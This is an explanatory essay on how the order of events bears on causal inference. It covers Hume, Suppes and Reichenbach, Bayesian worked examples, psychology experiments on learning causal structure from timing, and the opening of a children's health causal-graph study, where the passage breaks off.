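# Inferring causes from the order of events: when temporal precedence helps a learner with little data, and when it misleads

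## What the order of events can and cannot show about causes

Causal inference is finding out, from observation or experiment, which events cause which others. People and animals do it constantly, and statisticians have written programs that do it. One of the easiest clues to get is temporal precedence, the fact that one event happened before another. Someone who has seen a thing happen only once has almost no statistical evidence, but usually knows which event came first.

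If A happened on Monday and B on Tuesday, then for all practical purposes B did not cause A. This follows from the temporal priority principle, that an effect does not come before its cause. Concluding that A caused B is much riskier, and doing so merely because A came first is the post hoc fallacy, named after the Latin *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"). For example, roosters crow before sunrise. This order shows that the crowing was not caused by that morning's sunrise, but it does not make it any more plausible that crowing causes the sun to rise.

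Ruling out events that came too late sometimes identifies the cause, so it is easy to start treating an earlier event as the cause just because it came first. Rankin and McCormack (2013), in *The temporal priority principle*, showed a hundred children aged three and four a ball rolling down a runway, then a jack-in-the-box popping up, then another ball rolling. The children had to judge which ball made the jack pop up, and as a group they did better than chance. The order of events identifies the first ball as the cause here because the experiment offered only two candidates and the second rolled too late. Outside a laboratory, ruling out late events still leaves many that came early enough. Popa (2020), in *A Psychological Approach to Causal Understanding and the Temporal Asymmetry*, argues that people nonetheless base their first idea of cause on succession and bring in other evidence afterwards.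 Popa accepts that succession alone is insufficient, because the two events may have coincided by chance or may both be results of something else.

### Hume's three marks

In *Of probability; and of the idea of cause and effect*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume examined pairs of things that everyone regards as cause and effect to find what they have in common. He found contiguity, meaning that the two are next to each other in space and time or are joined by a chain of intermediate causes, and priority, meaning that the cause comes before the effect. When one ball strikes another, an observer sees the first approach and the second move, but Hume could find nothing further in that one collision. Yet he held that these two relations cannot be the whole of causation, because one thing can be next to another and come before it without anyone considering it the cause.

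So Hume turned from the single instance to many instances. His third mark is constant conjunction, which means that things like the first are always followed by things like the second. *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects* later lists eight working rules, beginning with the three marks, and says that constant union is chiefly what makes the causal relation. Without the order in time, however, constant conjunction has no direction. If every A comes with a B and every B with an A, either could be the cause, and the observer needs priority to tell which one is.

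Philosophers disagree about whether a cause must come before its effect. Hume argued that the two cannot be simultaneous. If one cause could act at the same instant as its effect, he reasoned, all causes would have to, because a cause that exists for a time without producing its effect is not the complete cause. But then the effect's own effects would also occur at that instant, and so on, until all events happened at once. Hume did not rely heavily on this argument, and told unpersuaded readers that "the affair is of no great importance". Backward causation, in which the effect comes before the cause, has had defenders since Michael Dummett argued for its coherence against Antony Flew in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) sets out the best-known objection, which Max Black published in 1956. Once the supposed effect has happened, someone could prevent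 the supposed cause, leaving it unclear what produced the effect.

Everyday learners can set aside questions about simultaneous and backward causation. The temporal priority principle, stated as "an effect does not come before its cause", holds even if some causes are simultaneous with their effects, and no everyday phenomenon seems to require causes that work backwards. A more ordinary problem does more harm. The principle applies to when events happened, but people often know only when someone noticed them. For example, a smoker with an undiagnosed tumour may feel unwell, give up cigarettes, and get the diagnosis a month later, so the records place quitting before the cancer even though the tumour came first.

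### The barometer and the storm

An event can have all three of Hume's marks of a cause without being one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) retells an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which a fall in atmospheric pressure causes both a drop in a barometer's column of mercury and, shortly afterwards, a storm. The drop comes before the storm, is close to it in time and place, and, we may suppose, is followed by a storm every time.

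The order of events alone does not show what would happen if someone intervened. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the mercury down by hand on a fine day does not bring one. This suggests defining a cause by the effect of an intervention: A causes B if changing A from outside, without disturbing anything else that affects B, would change B or its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives more detailed conditions. The intervention must completely replace whatever normally determines A, and it must affect B only through A. Giving a patient a pill is therefore a poor test of the drug inside it, because the act of treatment may itself help the patient. The intervention must also not depend on anything that affects B by another route. An experimenter who freely chooses to lower the mercury whenever the pressure falls will still find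 that storms follow, even though lowering the mercury does not cause them.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" for setting a thing, as against seeing it. For the barometer,

P(storm | mercury low) > P(storm), but P(storm | do(mercury low)) = P(storm),

where the bar means "given that". A low reading is a good reason to expect a storm and a useless way of making one. There is a circle in this definition, since to intervene on something is already to cause it to change. It is a tolerable circle, because one can know that a hand moved the mercury without yet knowing whether mercury moves the weather.

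A causal graph shows such facts with arrows that run from direct causes to their effects and never form a loop. The barometer's graph has arrows from pressure to mercury and from pressure to storm, but none between mercury and storm. Pressure is a common cause, or confounder, meaning a third factor that influences two events and so makes them go together without either causing the other.

If X concerns an earlier time than Y, the learner can discard every causal graph in which Y influences X. For three events there are 25 loop-free graphs. If the learner knows the order of all three, each of the three pairs either has a forward arrow or has none, which leaves 8 graphs. Knowing the order therefore rules out 17 graphs before the learner has counted any cases. (Patterns of correlation can sometimes establish the direction of an arrow without information about time, a method discussed below with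 a children's health study.) But the remaining 8 include the graph with no arrows, so order alone cannot show that any of the events influences another. And if the learner has never heard of atmospheric pressure, the true graph, which includes it, is not among the 8.

### Correlation, contingency and base rate

Most causes are less reliable than a falling barometer. Plenty of smokers never get lung cancer. Since the middle of the twentieth century philosophers have therefore tended to replace Hume's "always followed by" with "more probable given". The simplest measure of this is contingency, the probability of the outcome with the candidate cause minus its probability without:

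contingency = P(outcome | cause) − P(outcome | no cause).

The second term is the base rate, how often the outcome occurs when the candidate cause is absent.

Suppes (1984), in *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality*, works with old figures on inoculation against cholera, covering 818 people.

| | Escaped cholera | Attacked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculated | 276 | 3 | 279 |
| Not inoculated | 473 | 66 | 539 |

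Of the people inoculated, 98.9 per cent escaped cholera. The base rate of escape, among people not inoculated, was 87.8 per cent, so the contingency is about 0.11. The association also holds in reverse. Of the 749 people who escaped, 37 per cent had been inoculated, compared with 4 per cent of the 69 who fell ill. Escaping cholera therefore "raises the probability" of having been inoculated, just as inoculation raises the probability of escape. Whenever C makes E more probable, E makes C more probable, so comparing these percentages cannot show which is the cause. The reader knows which it is from the order of events, because the inoculation came first.

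The order of events does not make it any more certain that the inoculation worked. If people in cleaner houses were also more willing to be inoculated, the results could look the same even if the serum was useless.

Contingency and base rate give a learner different information. *Causality*, a set of slides for a machine-learning course at the University of British Columbia, describes two experiments, each with 60 treated and 60 untreated mice. In the first, 36 treated mice show an effect, against 30 untreated mice. In the second, a different chemical is used, and all 60 treated mice show an effect, against 54 untreated mice. The contingency, which is the difference between the treated and untreated rates, is 0.1 in both experiments. But in the first, about 30 of the treated mice would have stayed unaffected without the chemical, and 24 did, so the chemical changed the outcome for perhaps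 a fifth of the mice it could have changed. In the second, only about 6 treated mice would have stayed unaffected without the chemical, and all of them showed the effect. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005) call deciding whether one cause and one effect are connected the most basic problem of causal induction. Even for this problem, a learner needs both the contingency and the base rate, and can't get either from a single observed sequence.

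### Reichenbach and Suppes

In *The Direction of Time* (1956), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a general rule for inferring causes from correlations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains it, if A and B occur together more often than chance would predict, then A causes B, B causes A, or some earlier C causes both. Knowing that A came first rules out "B causes A", but an earlier C could still have caused both. The post hoc fallacy is to ignore that possibility and conclude that A caused B. With little data, A and B may also have occurred together by chance, with no real correlation between them.

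Reichenbach's test for a common cause is screening off. C screens off A from B if, once C is known, A tells us nothing more about B:

P(B | A and C) = P(B | C).

Once a forecaster knows that the pressure has fallen, the barometer reading does not change the probability of a storm, even if the barometer jams and the mercury stays up. The reading must also make no difference when the pressure has not fallen. Clark Glymour, in *As Time Goes By*, finds that Reichenbach wavered on this requirement, sometimes meaning independence for every value of the third factor (here, pressure) and sometimes only for particular values. The first, stricter meaning is now the usual one.

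Reichenbach's example can be worked through with numbers. The leading lady and leading man of a theatre company eat at the same restaurants. On one night in ten the food is bad, and each falls ill with probability 0.8; on other nights each falls ill with probability 0.1. Each is therefore ill on 17 per cent of nights, and both are ill on 7.3 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent if their illnesses were independent. Suppose also, as Reichenbach did not, that the lady's symptoms always appear an hour before the man's. A stage manager who recorded their illnesses would find that the man falls ill 43 per cent of the time when she does and 12 per cent of the time when she doesn't. Her illness comes first, and the contingency (the difference between those two probabilities) is 0.31, but she has not infected him. The link disappears once the manager takes the food into account, because after a bad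 dinner the man falls ill with probability 0.8 whether or not she does.

Patrick Suppes, a philosopher at Stanford, turned these ideas into definitions in 1970. An event B is a prima facie cause of A if B occurs earlier than A and A is more probable given B than it is overall. B is a spurious cause if it passes that test, but there is a set of still earlier alternatives, one of which must hold, such that once we know which one holds, B makes no difference to the probability of A. A prima facie cause that is not spurious is genuine. Suppes (1982), in *Problems of Causal Analysis in the Social Sciences*, gives the falling barometer as the typical spurious cause. Cholera inoculation passes as prima facie, which is all that the table can establish. (Economists use a relative of this test on whole series of figures, to see whether the past of one helps to predict another.)

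In these definitions, the order of events determines which event is the candidate cause and limits which other factors can disqualify it. For example, smoking causes lung cancer partly by leaving tar in the lungs. If it worked only through tar, then among people with the same amount of tar in their lungs, smoking would make no further difference to the risk of cancer, and tar would screen off smoking from cancer. Smoking would still be a cause of cancer, and under Suppes's definition the tar cannot disqualify it because the tar comes after the smoking.

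Suppes's definitions still misclassify some cases. A true cause can fail even the prima facie test. For example, if country people smoke more than city people, and city air causes even more lung cancer than cigarettes do, smokers as a whole may get less lung cancer than non-smokers, even though smokers get more within the city and within the country. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright worried about the opposite failure, in which something that is not a cause counts as one. She imagined a factory process that makes a useful chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant whenever, and only when, it makes the chemical. Neither substance causes the other, but knowing that the process has started does not make them independent, because they appear together with probability 0.8, where independence would give 0.64. If the chemical appeared a moment earlier, it would count by Suppes's definitions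 as a genuine cause of the pollution. Glymour replies that no such factory exists, which is a fair answer if the aim is a rule of thumb for the actual world.

Suppes's definition of a genuine cause also has a practical weakness for a learner with little data. It requires that no earlier factor screen off the cause from its effect, but a learner can check only the factors they have thought of. Suppes therefore held that a cause is genuine only relative to a set of concepts. Someone without the concept of air pressure would take a falling barometer to be a genuine cause of a storm.

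### How much one sequence is worth

None of this makes order worthless as positive evidence. A thing that happens soon after a candidate cause does count for that cause, and Bayes's rule gives the amount. Lu (2008) states the rule for causal hypotheses:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

H is the hypothesis and D the data. P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data came in; P(D | H) is the likelihood, how probable the data are if the hypothesis is true; and P(H | D) is the posterior, the probability afterwards. Write the rule out once for "there is a link" and once for "there is no link", divide one by the other, and P(D) cancels:

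posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

Suppose a cellar has a pump and a panel of unlabelled switches, exactly one of which starts the pump. A tenant flips a switch, and the pump comes on within the hour. Is that switch the one that starts the pump?

The pump also starts by itself at random, about once in ten hours. If the switch does not control the pump, the probability of the tenant's observation is the probability of at least one random start in a given hour, which is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 0.095. We assume that the right switch has a bad contact and starts the pump within the hour four times in five. The pump then stays off only if the contact fails (0.2) and there is no random start (0.905), which has probability 0.18, so the pump comes on with probability 0.82. The likelihood ratio is 0.82 divided by 0.095, about 8.6.

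If the panel has a hundred switches, the prior is 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 8.6 gives a posterior of about 8 per cent, and the tenant should keep looking. If the panel has two switches, the prior is 1 in 2 and the posterior is about 90 per cent. The tenant has seen the same thing in both cellars, so the number of switches determines whether "it came on after I threw the switch, so that must be the one" is a blunder or a sensible bet.

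The base rate matters as much as the prior does. Here is the same observation for pumps that start by themselves more often or less often:

| Chance starts | Probability if dud | Probability if right switch | Likelihood ratio | Posterior, prior 1 in 100 | Posterior, prior 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.5 | 1.5% | 59% |
| One in 10 hours | 0.095 | 0.82 | 8.6 | 8% | 90% |
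| One in 1,000 hours | 0.001 | 0.80 | about 800 | 89% | 99.9% |

When a pump hardly ever starts on its own, seeing it start once after a switch is flipped is nearly enough to identify which of a hundred switches controls it. The same observation is almost useless if the pump often starts on its own.

Hume's other two marks, temporal contiguity (closeness in time) and constant conjunction, also affect how much the tenant can learn. If the tenant goes away and learns only that the ten-hourly pump came on at some point in the next 24 hours, the observation is almost useless, because a chance start in that period has probability 0.91 and the likelihood ratio drops to about 1.1. Constant conjunction helps because each repetition multiplies the odds again. In the hundred-switch cellar, a second success raises the posterior from 8 to about 43 per cent and a third raises it to about 87, provided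 that the trials are independent. A failure divides the odds by five. If the pump had started just before the tenant touched the panel, that throw would not have caused that start, and the tenant would have learned nothing about the switch, because the start was equally probable with a working switch or a dud.

So far, chance has been the only alternative explanation. Suppose instead that a caretaker throws the switch whenever the cellar floods, and that a float inside the pump starts it when the water rises. The pump would then start after the switch was thrown almost every time, even if the switch did nothing. The likelihood ratio between "the switch starts the pump" and "the flood causes both events" is therefore close to 1, and it stays close to 1 after a hundred wet days. As with the barometer, repetition doesn't help rule out a common cause, although it helped rule out chance. The caretaker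 would learn more by throwing the switch on a few dry days, chosen by tossing a coin, because the float would not start the pump on those days.

Real learners seldom have a panel with a countable number of switches, and their priors come from what they already believe about how things work. In *Theory-Based Causal Induction*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2009) place causal learning on a scale according to how much data people need. People who know little about a domain and must rely on frequencies typically need tens of cases to reach a confident conclusion. They need a handful for a simple machine, and may need just one when they see one object knock into another. Edmond Halley had three sightings of comets, in 1531, 1607 and 1682, on similar paths and about 76 years apart. Using Newton's physics, he inferred a common cause, a single comet on a closed orbit, rather than supposing that each comet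 caused the next. He correctly predicted its return in 1758.

This dependence on prior belief can also mislead. Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out that someone who reasons correctly from a wrong theory may hold false beliefs even after long experience. Suppes gives the example of astrology. Ptolemy began reasonably, with the influence of the sun and moon on the seasons and the tides, but went on to attribute the fierceness of the Britons and Gauls to their familiarity with Mars.

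## A virus in a computer network: how people infer causal structure from order

Events can come to light in a different order from the one in which they happened, as with the smoker who quits a month before the diagnosis. In 2006 the psychologists David Lagnado and Steven Sloman published an experiment on how people reason when those two orders may differ. Participants repeatedly watched a virus spread through a small computer network and had to work out which computers were connected. *The Arrow of Time Through the Causal Lens* (Bechlivanidis, 2015) describes a scenario with four computers. According to the instructions, a computer always caught the virus from another one connected to it. The virus could then stay hidden for a varying length of time before it appeared on the screen, so a computer that showed it late might have caught it early.

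Because the virus spread more than once, participants could also use covariation, or which computers tended to show the virus on the same runs. Covariation was the better guide because it did not depend on how long the virus stayed hidden, but most participants chose networks that matched the order in which the virus appeared. *Rational Causal Induction From Events in Time* (Gong, Pacer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who frequently saw the virus appear on A, then C, then B. They tended to say that B caught it from C and not from A, even though on some runs A and B showed the virus and C did not.

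### Order of appearance and order of infection

Suppose that A passes the virus to B, and B passes it to C. B catches the virus one second after A, and C one second after B. If B's screen takes five seconds to show the infection and the other screens show it at once, a viewer sees A, then C, then B. Someone who mistakes this for the order of infection will infer the chain A → C → B, which reverses the link between B and C and replaces the link from A to B with one from A to C.

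Covariation would correct the mistake. Suppose that each link passes the virus on four times in five, and that every run starts from A. In 100 runs, three possible networks would on average give these results:

| Computers showing the virus | A → B → C | A → C → B | A → B and A → C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| A and B only | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| A and C only | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| A only | 20 | 20 | 4 |

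A single run with the virus on A and B but not on C refutes A → C → B, because in that network B can catch the virus only from C. The same run is consistent with a network in which A infects both B and C. But that network should also produce some runs with the virus on A and C only, so if none appear in a hundred runs, it becomes implausible.

The order on the screen still has some value, and how much depends on how long the virus stays hidden compared with how long it takes to travel. Say that B catches the virus t seconds before C, and that each screen lags by a random time with an average of m seconds. If the lags are independent and follow an exponential distribution (the virus is equally likely to appear at any moment, however long it has already been hidden), then

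P(C appears before B) = ½ × e^(−t/m).

With a travel time of one second and an average lag of one second, the screens show B and C in the wrong order 18 per cent of the time. With an average lag of ten seconds, this rises to 45 per cent, which is close to chance. In that case, seeing C appear first favours C having caught the virus first over B having done so by only 1.2 to 1.

Even weak evidence like this adds up over repeated runs. Twenty runs that all showed C first would favour "C caught it first" by about 45 to 1, so someone who kept seeing that order had some reason to believe it. This reasoning fails if B's screen is always slow, because the wrong order then appears on every run and repetition only makes the viewer more confident in it.

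### Scoring structures by the orders they allow

Lagnado and Sloman set order against covariation. In *Time in Causal Structure Learning*, Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2018) removed covariation to see what people conclude from timing alone. Participants watched short clips of a "device" made of three circles, A, B and E, which changed colour one after another. All three changed in every clip, so participants could learn nothing from which circles changed. They then divided 100 percentage points among seven diagrams of how the device might work.

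To predict the answers, the researchers built a Bayesian model that uses only the order of events. Each causal structure allows only some orders. If it allows N orders, the model gives each a likelihood of 1/N. The chain A → B → E allows only one order. The fork from A, in which A causes both B and E, allows three, because B may light up before, after or together with E. In the model, events that happen together cannot cause each other.

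Suppose a participant sees A, then B, then E, and starts with a prior of 1/7 for each structure. The equal priors cancel, so each structure's posterior is its likelihood divided by the sum of all seven likelihoods, 31/15.

| Structure | Orders allowed (N) | Likelihood of A, B, E | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A → B → E | 1 | 1 | 15/31 (48%) |
| Chain B → A → E | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fork from A (A → B, A → E) | 3 | 1/3 | 5/31 (16%) |
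| Fork from B (B → A, B → E) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Collider (E needs both A and B) | 3 | 1/3 | 5/31 (16%) |
| A → E, with B unconnected | 5 | 1/5 | 3/31 (10%) |
| B → E, with A unconnected | 5 | 1/5 | 3/31 (10%) |

The temporal priority principle explains the two zeros, but not why the chain scores three times as high as the fork, since both are compatible with the observed order. The chain scores higher because it could only have produced that order, whereas the fork would have produced a different one two times in three.

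With each further clip, the learner multiplies the likelihoods. After three clips that all run A, B, E, the chain has a posterior of 92 per cent. If the fourth clip then runs A, E, B, the chain's posterior drops to zero, because B cannot have caused E if E happened first. The fork from A now has 89 per cent, and A → E alone has the remaining 11. A single reversal rules out the chain, however many clips ran in the usual order, provided that the links always work and the learner has seen the order correctly.

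The chain's lead after a single clip is less secure than it looks in the table. The 1/N rule treats an exact tie between B and E as being as likely as either one coming first, although two events with varying delays would almost never coincide exactly. Leaving out ties lowers the chain's probability from 48 per cent to 38. The choice of structures matters much more. All seven contain at least one real cause of E, so a participant cannot answer that the three events were unrelated. A structure with no links would allow all 13 possible orders, counting ties. Someone who was 99 per cent sure of it beforehand would still be 96 per cent sure after seeing A, B, E. The seven structures also leave out a hidden common cause of all three events. The experiment measures how people choose among causal links when they know that some exist, but for most sequences in ordinary life they don't know that.

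### How closely people follow the order model

In the experiment on single clips, 31 people judged nine devices, watching one clip of each several times. In most of the clips, A lit up at the start and E one second later, and the researchers varied when B lit up in between. The chain was the most popular answer whenever the events came in the order A, B, E, whether B followed A after a twentieth of a second or almost the full second. The order model fit 22 participants' judgments better than a rival model that also used the length of the delays.

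Timing did have a small effect. When B came right after A, participants moved some points to the collider, and when B came just before E, they moved some to the fork. Both shifts make sense if participants expect the links in one device to take about the same time. If A causes both B and E with similar delays, B and E should light up at nearly the same moment.

Another 40 people saw four clips of each device. Before the task they said how probable they thought each structure was, and afterwards they said how often each structure would produce each order. They gave more weight to orders that implied equal delays, whereas the 1/N rule weights all possible orders equally. The delay model now matched 24 people better, and the order model matched 15 better. Twelve people's answers tracked only the order model, eight people's tracked only the delay model, and 11 people's tracked both.

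An earlier study of 86 people shows how much people revise their causal judgments when the order of events changes. In *The order of things*, Bramley, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2014) showed participants clips of a device. In the first clip, A and B occurred together, followed by E. The order was A, B, E in the second and B, A, E in the third. After these three clips, the order model assigns the collider a probability of 70 per cent, and participants gave it 53 per cent. In the fourth clip the order was A, E, B, which rules out every structure except A → E alone. The model therefore raises the probability of that structure from 15 to 100 per cent, but participants raised it only from 7 to 37 per cent and still gave the collider 20 per cent.

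Participants' answers moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough. Forgetting is an unlikely reason, because participants who could look at a summary of the earlier clips gave much the same answers as those who could not. Some may have been cautious about all the evidence. Others may have misunderstood the collider, which needed both A and B according to the instructions. In the later experiments, some people treated it as if either was enough, and if so, the last clip does not rule it out.

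### Telling a chain from a fork by the delays

People cannot tell a chain from a fork by order alone if the events always come in the same order. In two further experiments, participants started a device by clicking on S, after which A lit up and then B. The device was either the chain S → A → B or a fork in which S caused A and B separately. In both cases B followed S after about two seconds, and participants ran each device 12 times.

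The delays differed from run to run, and their variation gives the answer. In a chain, B has to wait for A, so when A is late B is late too. In a fork, a late A makes no difference to B. If the delays on the links are independent, then

chain: Var(S to B) = Var(S to A) + Var(A to B)

fork: Var(A to B) = Var(S to A) + Var(S to B),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The delay distributions that the researchers used imply these standard deviations, in milliseconds:

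| Device | S to A | A to B | S to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, steady link from A to B | 447 | 32 | 448 |
| Fork, steady link from S to B | 447 | 452 | 63 |
| Chain, unsteady link from A to B | 447 | 447 | 632 |
| Fork, unsteady link from S to B | 447 | 775 | 632 |

With steady links, the chain and the fork are easy to tell apart. B always comes one second after A in the chain, but two seconds after S in the fork, regardless of when A occurs. With unsteady links, the time from S to B varies equally in both devices, and only the gap between A and B differs.

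The first of these experiments tested 104 undergraduates at University College London. After six runs, they rated the chain 10 percentage points more likely when the device was a chain than when it was a fork. The difference grew to 22 points after 12 runs, and to 34 after they saw the timelines of all 12 runs side by side. So people can use delays to distinguish two structures that cannot be told apart by order, though they need far more runs than they do to learn from a change of order.

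Participants did not quite follow the mathematically recommended method. They remained at chance on the fork with the steady link until they saw the timelines, although it should be easy to recognise. To recognise it from the runs alone, they had to notice the steady two-second gap between S and B while A lit up at unpredictable moments in between. Of the features of the clips that Bramley and colleagues tested, the irregularity of the gap between A and B best predicted people's answers. Their full Bayesian calculation never improved the predictions enough to be included in the statistical model. Many people seem to have started with the chain, because the events came one after another, and given it up only if the gap between A and B looked too irregular.

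A further experiment with 60 people supports this account. The new devices had a steady delay from S to A, so A was never late and B could not be late as a result. The delays therefore gave little or no reason to prefer either structure. Participants still leaned towards the chain on three of the four new devices. The exception was a fork with a particularly irregular gap between A and B.

### Before-and-after readings, and instructions to ignore timing

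People also rely on order when they compare one measurement with the next. Benjamin Rottman and Frank Keil published seven experiments on this in 2012. One scenario involves an amoeba that sometimes produces two hormones. Suppose it is producing neither. An experimenter then stimulates one hormone, and the other appears as well. The natural conclusion is that the first hormone causes the second, because the second was absent in the reading just before.

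That conclusion requires the two readings to come from the same amoeba. If the experimenter takes a new amoeba each time, the earlier reading gives no information about whether the new one was already producing the second hormone. Rottman and Keil's participants still paid attention to changes from one reading to the next when the story strongly suggested that the readings were independent, and their order was only the order in which they were presented.

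In studies cited by Bramley and colleagues, participants often kept treating the timing of events as evidence after researchers had asked them not to (White, 2006; McCormack, Bramley and colleagues, 2016, *Children's use of interventions to learn causal structure*). Inferring causal structure without timing may be difficult. In four experiments that gave no information about time, White asked people to use changes in the populations of five species on a nature reserve to work out which preyed on which, and they did very poorly.

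### How delay affects judgement

Temporal contiguity usually strengthens causal judgements, much as it does conditioning in animals. In experiments by David Shanks and colleagues in 1989, participants pressed a key and judged how strongly this caused a triangle on the screen to light up. The contingency was high, at 0.75, but participants no longer detected it once the delay between the key press and the triangle lighting up exceeded two seconds.

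The experiment's design may explain part of that result. Gong and colleagues point out that people pressed less often when the delay was long, so they collected less evidence. If they pressed again before the triangle responded to an earlier press, the later press had no visible effect, which made the key look less effective than it was. Later experiments by Marc Buehner and co-workers removed these problems, but people still gave lower ratings to slower causes.

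People can be right to give slower causes lower ratings, because a longer wait leaves more time for the effect to occur by coincidence. But if the wait is five times as long and the effect occurs by itself only a fifth as often, a coincidence is just as probable as before, so the delay should not matter. Lagnado and Maarten Speekenbrink tested this in 2010 with a story about seismic waves and earthquakes. They lengthened the observation period for slow causes and lowered the base rate to match, and participants drew similar conclusions about slow and fast causes.

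People's knowledge of the mechanism also matters. Buehner and Jon May found between 2002 and 2004 that a longer delay need not weaken a causal impression if people expect the mechanism to take time. Buehner and McGregor (2006) reported in *Temporal delays can facilitate causal attribution* that a delay can even help. Participants put a ball into an apparatus in which it had to roll some way before reaching a light switch. They more readily judged that the ball had turned on the light when the light came on after a few seconds than when it came on instantly, which was too soon for the ball to have caused it.

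People also give higher causal ratings when the delay between two events is regular. Greville and Buehner found that participants gave higher ratings when delays ranged from 4.5 to 7.5 seconds than when they ranged from 3 to 9, though both averaged 6. This is also reasonable, because events that follow each other by coincidence are unlikely to do so at a regular delay.

### When children grasp temporal priority

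Researchers disagree about how early children understand that causes come before effects. Tecwyn, Mazumder and Buchsbaum (2023), in *One- and two-year-olds' causal interventions reveal a grasp of the temporal priority*, conclude that children grasp the principle within their second year. Kloos and Sloutsky (2008) doubt that children start out understanding how causes differ from effects, and note that children can often rely only on which events follow which. Rankin and McCormack's jack-in-the-box study found that a group of three- and four-year-olds performed above chance.

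Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Tecwyn and colleagues inferred what toddlers understood from their actions, whereas Rankin and McCormack asked children to judge which of two balls was responsible. Children may well be able to choose a useful action before they can answer a question about the past. They may also be able to choose it without a general rule about causes, simply by linking the action with what followed. Also, an average across three- and four-year-olds does not show how the youngest did.

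Children seem to learn later how long causes take to produce their effects. In a 1999 study by Anne Schlottmann, adults and children over ten accepted a delay when they knew that the mechanism needed time. Younger children still tended to choose the event immediately before the effect, even after seeing that the mechanism was slow. Children aged four to seven did better in a 1976 study by Roslyn Mendelson and Thomas Shultz, in which the children dropped marbles into a machine that rang a bell. Once the children had seen that the marble had to travel through a long tube, they chose the hole with the longer delay.

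Even adults do not treat the priority principle as a fixed rule in every task. In an experiment in *Much Ado About Nothing*, adults judged inferences about the order of events drawn from causal statements. They accepted 64 per cent of the inferences that the cause came first and 8 per cent of the inferences that the effect came first.

### When causal beliefs change the order people see

People's beliefs about causes can also change the order in which they perceive events. If a glass slips from someone's hand and shatters half a second before it reaches the floor, an observer who thinks the impact broke it may see the glass hit the floor and then break.

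In experiments by Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, participants who held a strong causal belief tended to report that the presumed cause had come first, even when it had come second. Bechlivanidis calls this causal reordering. It occurred with rules participants had just learned in a small simulated world of moving objects, and also with simple collisions that looked causal without any training. The effect persisted after repeated viewing, and participants misremembered what they had seen.

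In three later experiments, 607 adults watched a sequence in which C moved before B, although B looked like the cause of C's movement. The researchers asked them to indicate when each event occurred, not just which came first. Participants placed B too early and C too late, despite full attention and repeated viewings. These results are evidence against the explanation that people see the true order, or miss it, and fill in the sensible one when asked. *Causal Context Presented in Subsequent Event Modifies the Perceived Timing* proposes that observers infer both the order and the causal structure by combining prior expectations with what they see.

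If so, an observer's report of the order is not always independent evidence about the cause. Suppose that a neutral observer gets the order right 95 times in 100. When this observer reports that B came first, the report favours "B came first" over "C came first" by 19 to 1. A second observer, who already believes that B causes C, always gets the order right when B comes first, but when C comes first still reports B first 70 times in 100. The same report from this observer favours "B came first" by only about 1.4 to 1. Treating it as fresh support for the belief that B causes C counts the belief twice. A video recording or a clock solves the problem because it supplies the order independently of what anyone believes.

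This need not undermine order as a cue in general. The laboratory sequences last a few seconds at most, whereas people don't have to judge by eye the order of events days apart, such as the onset of illnesses. Reordering also requires a strong prior belief. In the virus experiment, the network was unfamiliar, so participants had to form their beliefs from the order on the screen. They could see that order clearly, but it might not have been the order of infection.

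### Whether following order is a mistake

People have good practical reasons to start with order. If each pair among four computers can have no link, a link in either direction, or links in both, there are 4,096 possible networks, and knowing the order of infection leaves only 64. Almost no one can remember enough to compare thousands of networks against a series of runs, but the order is easy to see. In ordinary life, people also usually see events in roughly the order they happen, as when a light comes on after someone presses the switch or a cup breaks when it lands.

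In *Beyond covariation*, Lagnado, Waldmann and colleagues (2007) describe people as forming a causal model from cues such as order, intervention and prior knowledge, then using statistical data to confirm or refute it. On this account, participants were sensible to begin with the network that the screens suggested. Their mistake was failing to change their minds when runs contradicted it.

Gong and colleagues defend human judgement more broadly, arguing that a single rational model of learning from time can explain seven sets of data, including the virus experiment. Such a model can explain why someone who sees A, C, B would prefer C as the cause of B. That preference could still be wrong in this experiment, because the instructions warned that a screen might show the virus long after the computer had caught it. A person could reason well from the times on the screen but be wrong to treat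 them as times of infection.

It is therefore fair to call the final answer an error, but not the first guess. The participants had been told that the cue was unreliable, and they had better evidence. Someone who still suspected that C infected B could have looked for runs in which B was infected but C was not. Someone with access to the network could have tested this more directly by unplugging C, starting the virus at A, and waiting long enough for any infection to show on B's screen.

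## A children's health study: giving an algorithm the order of measurements

People in the virus experiment saw an order that could differ from the order of infection, but researchers who follow the same children for years know the true order of what they measure. Birth weight comes before sleep at age six, which comes before body weight at twelve. A statistical program can use this knowledge cautiously by discarding every causal graph with an arrow that runs backwards in time and using the data to choose among the rest.

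Foraita, Witte and colleagues (2024) applied such a program to IDEFICS/I.Family, a European study of children's health, in *A longitudinal causal graph analysis investigating modifiable risk factors and obesity*. They wanted to find early habits that might cause obesity six years later. The study began in 2007 with 16,229 children aged two to nine in eight countries, and researchers examined them again about two and six years later. The analysis covers the 5,112 children who took part all three times. It has 51 variables, including diet, sleep, screen time, physical activity, parental education and body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height). Nobody had assigned the habits at random, so the program could use only correlations and the order of events.

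### What correlations leave open

Three measurements, A, B and C, might have correlations of 0.6 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.3 between A and C. Since 0.3 is exactly 0.6 × 0.5, B screens off A from C, meaning that A and C are uncorrelated among children with the same B. The chain A → B → C, the reverse chain C → B → A and the fork A ← B → C would all produce this pattern. If the relationships are linear and the variables follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, all three graphs can reproduce the correlations perfectly, so even data from a million children could not distinguish them.

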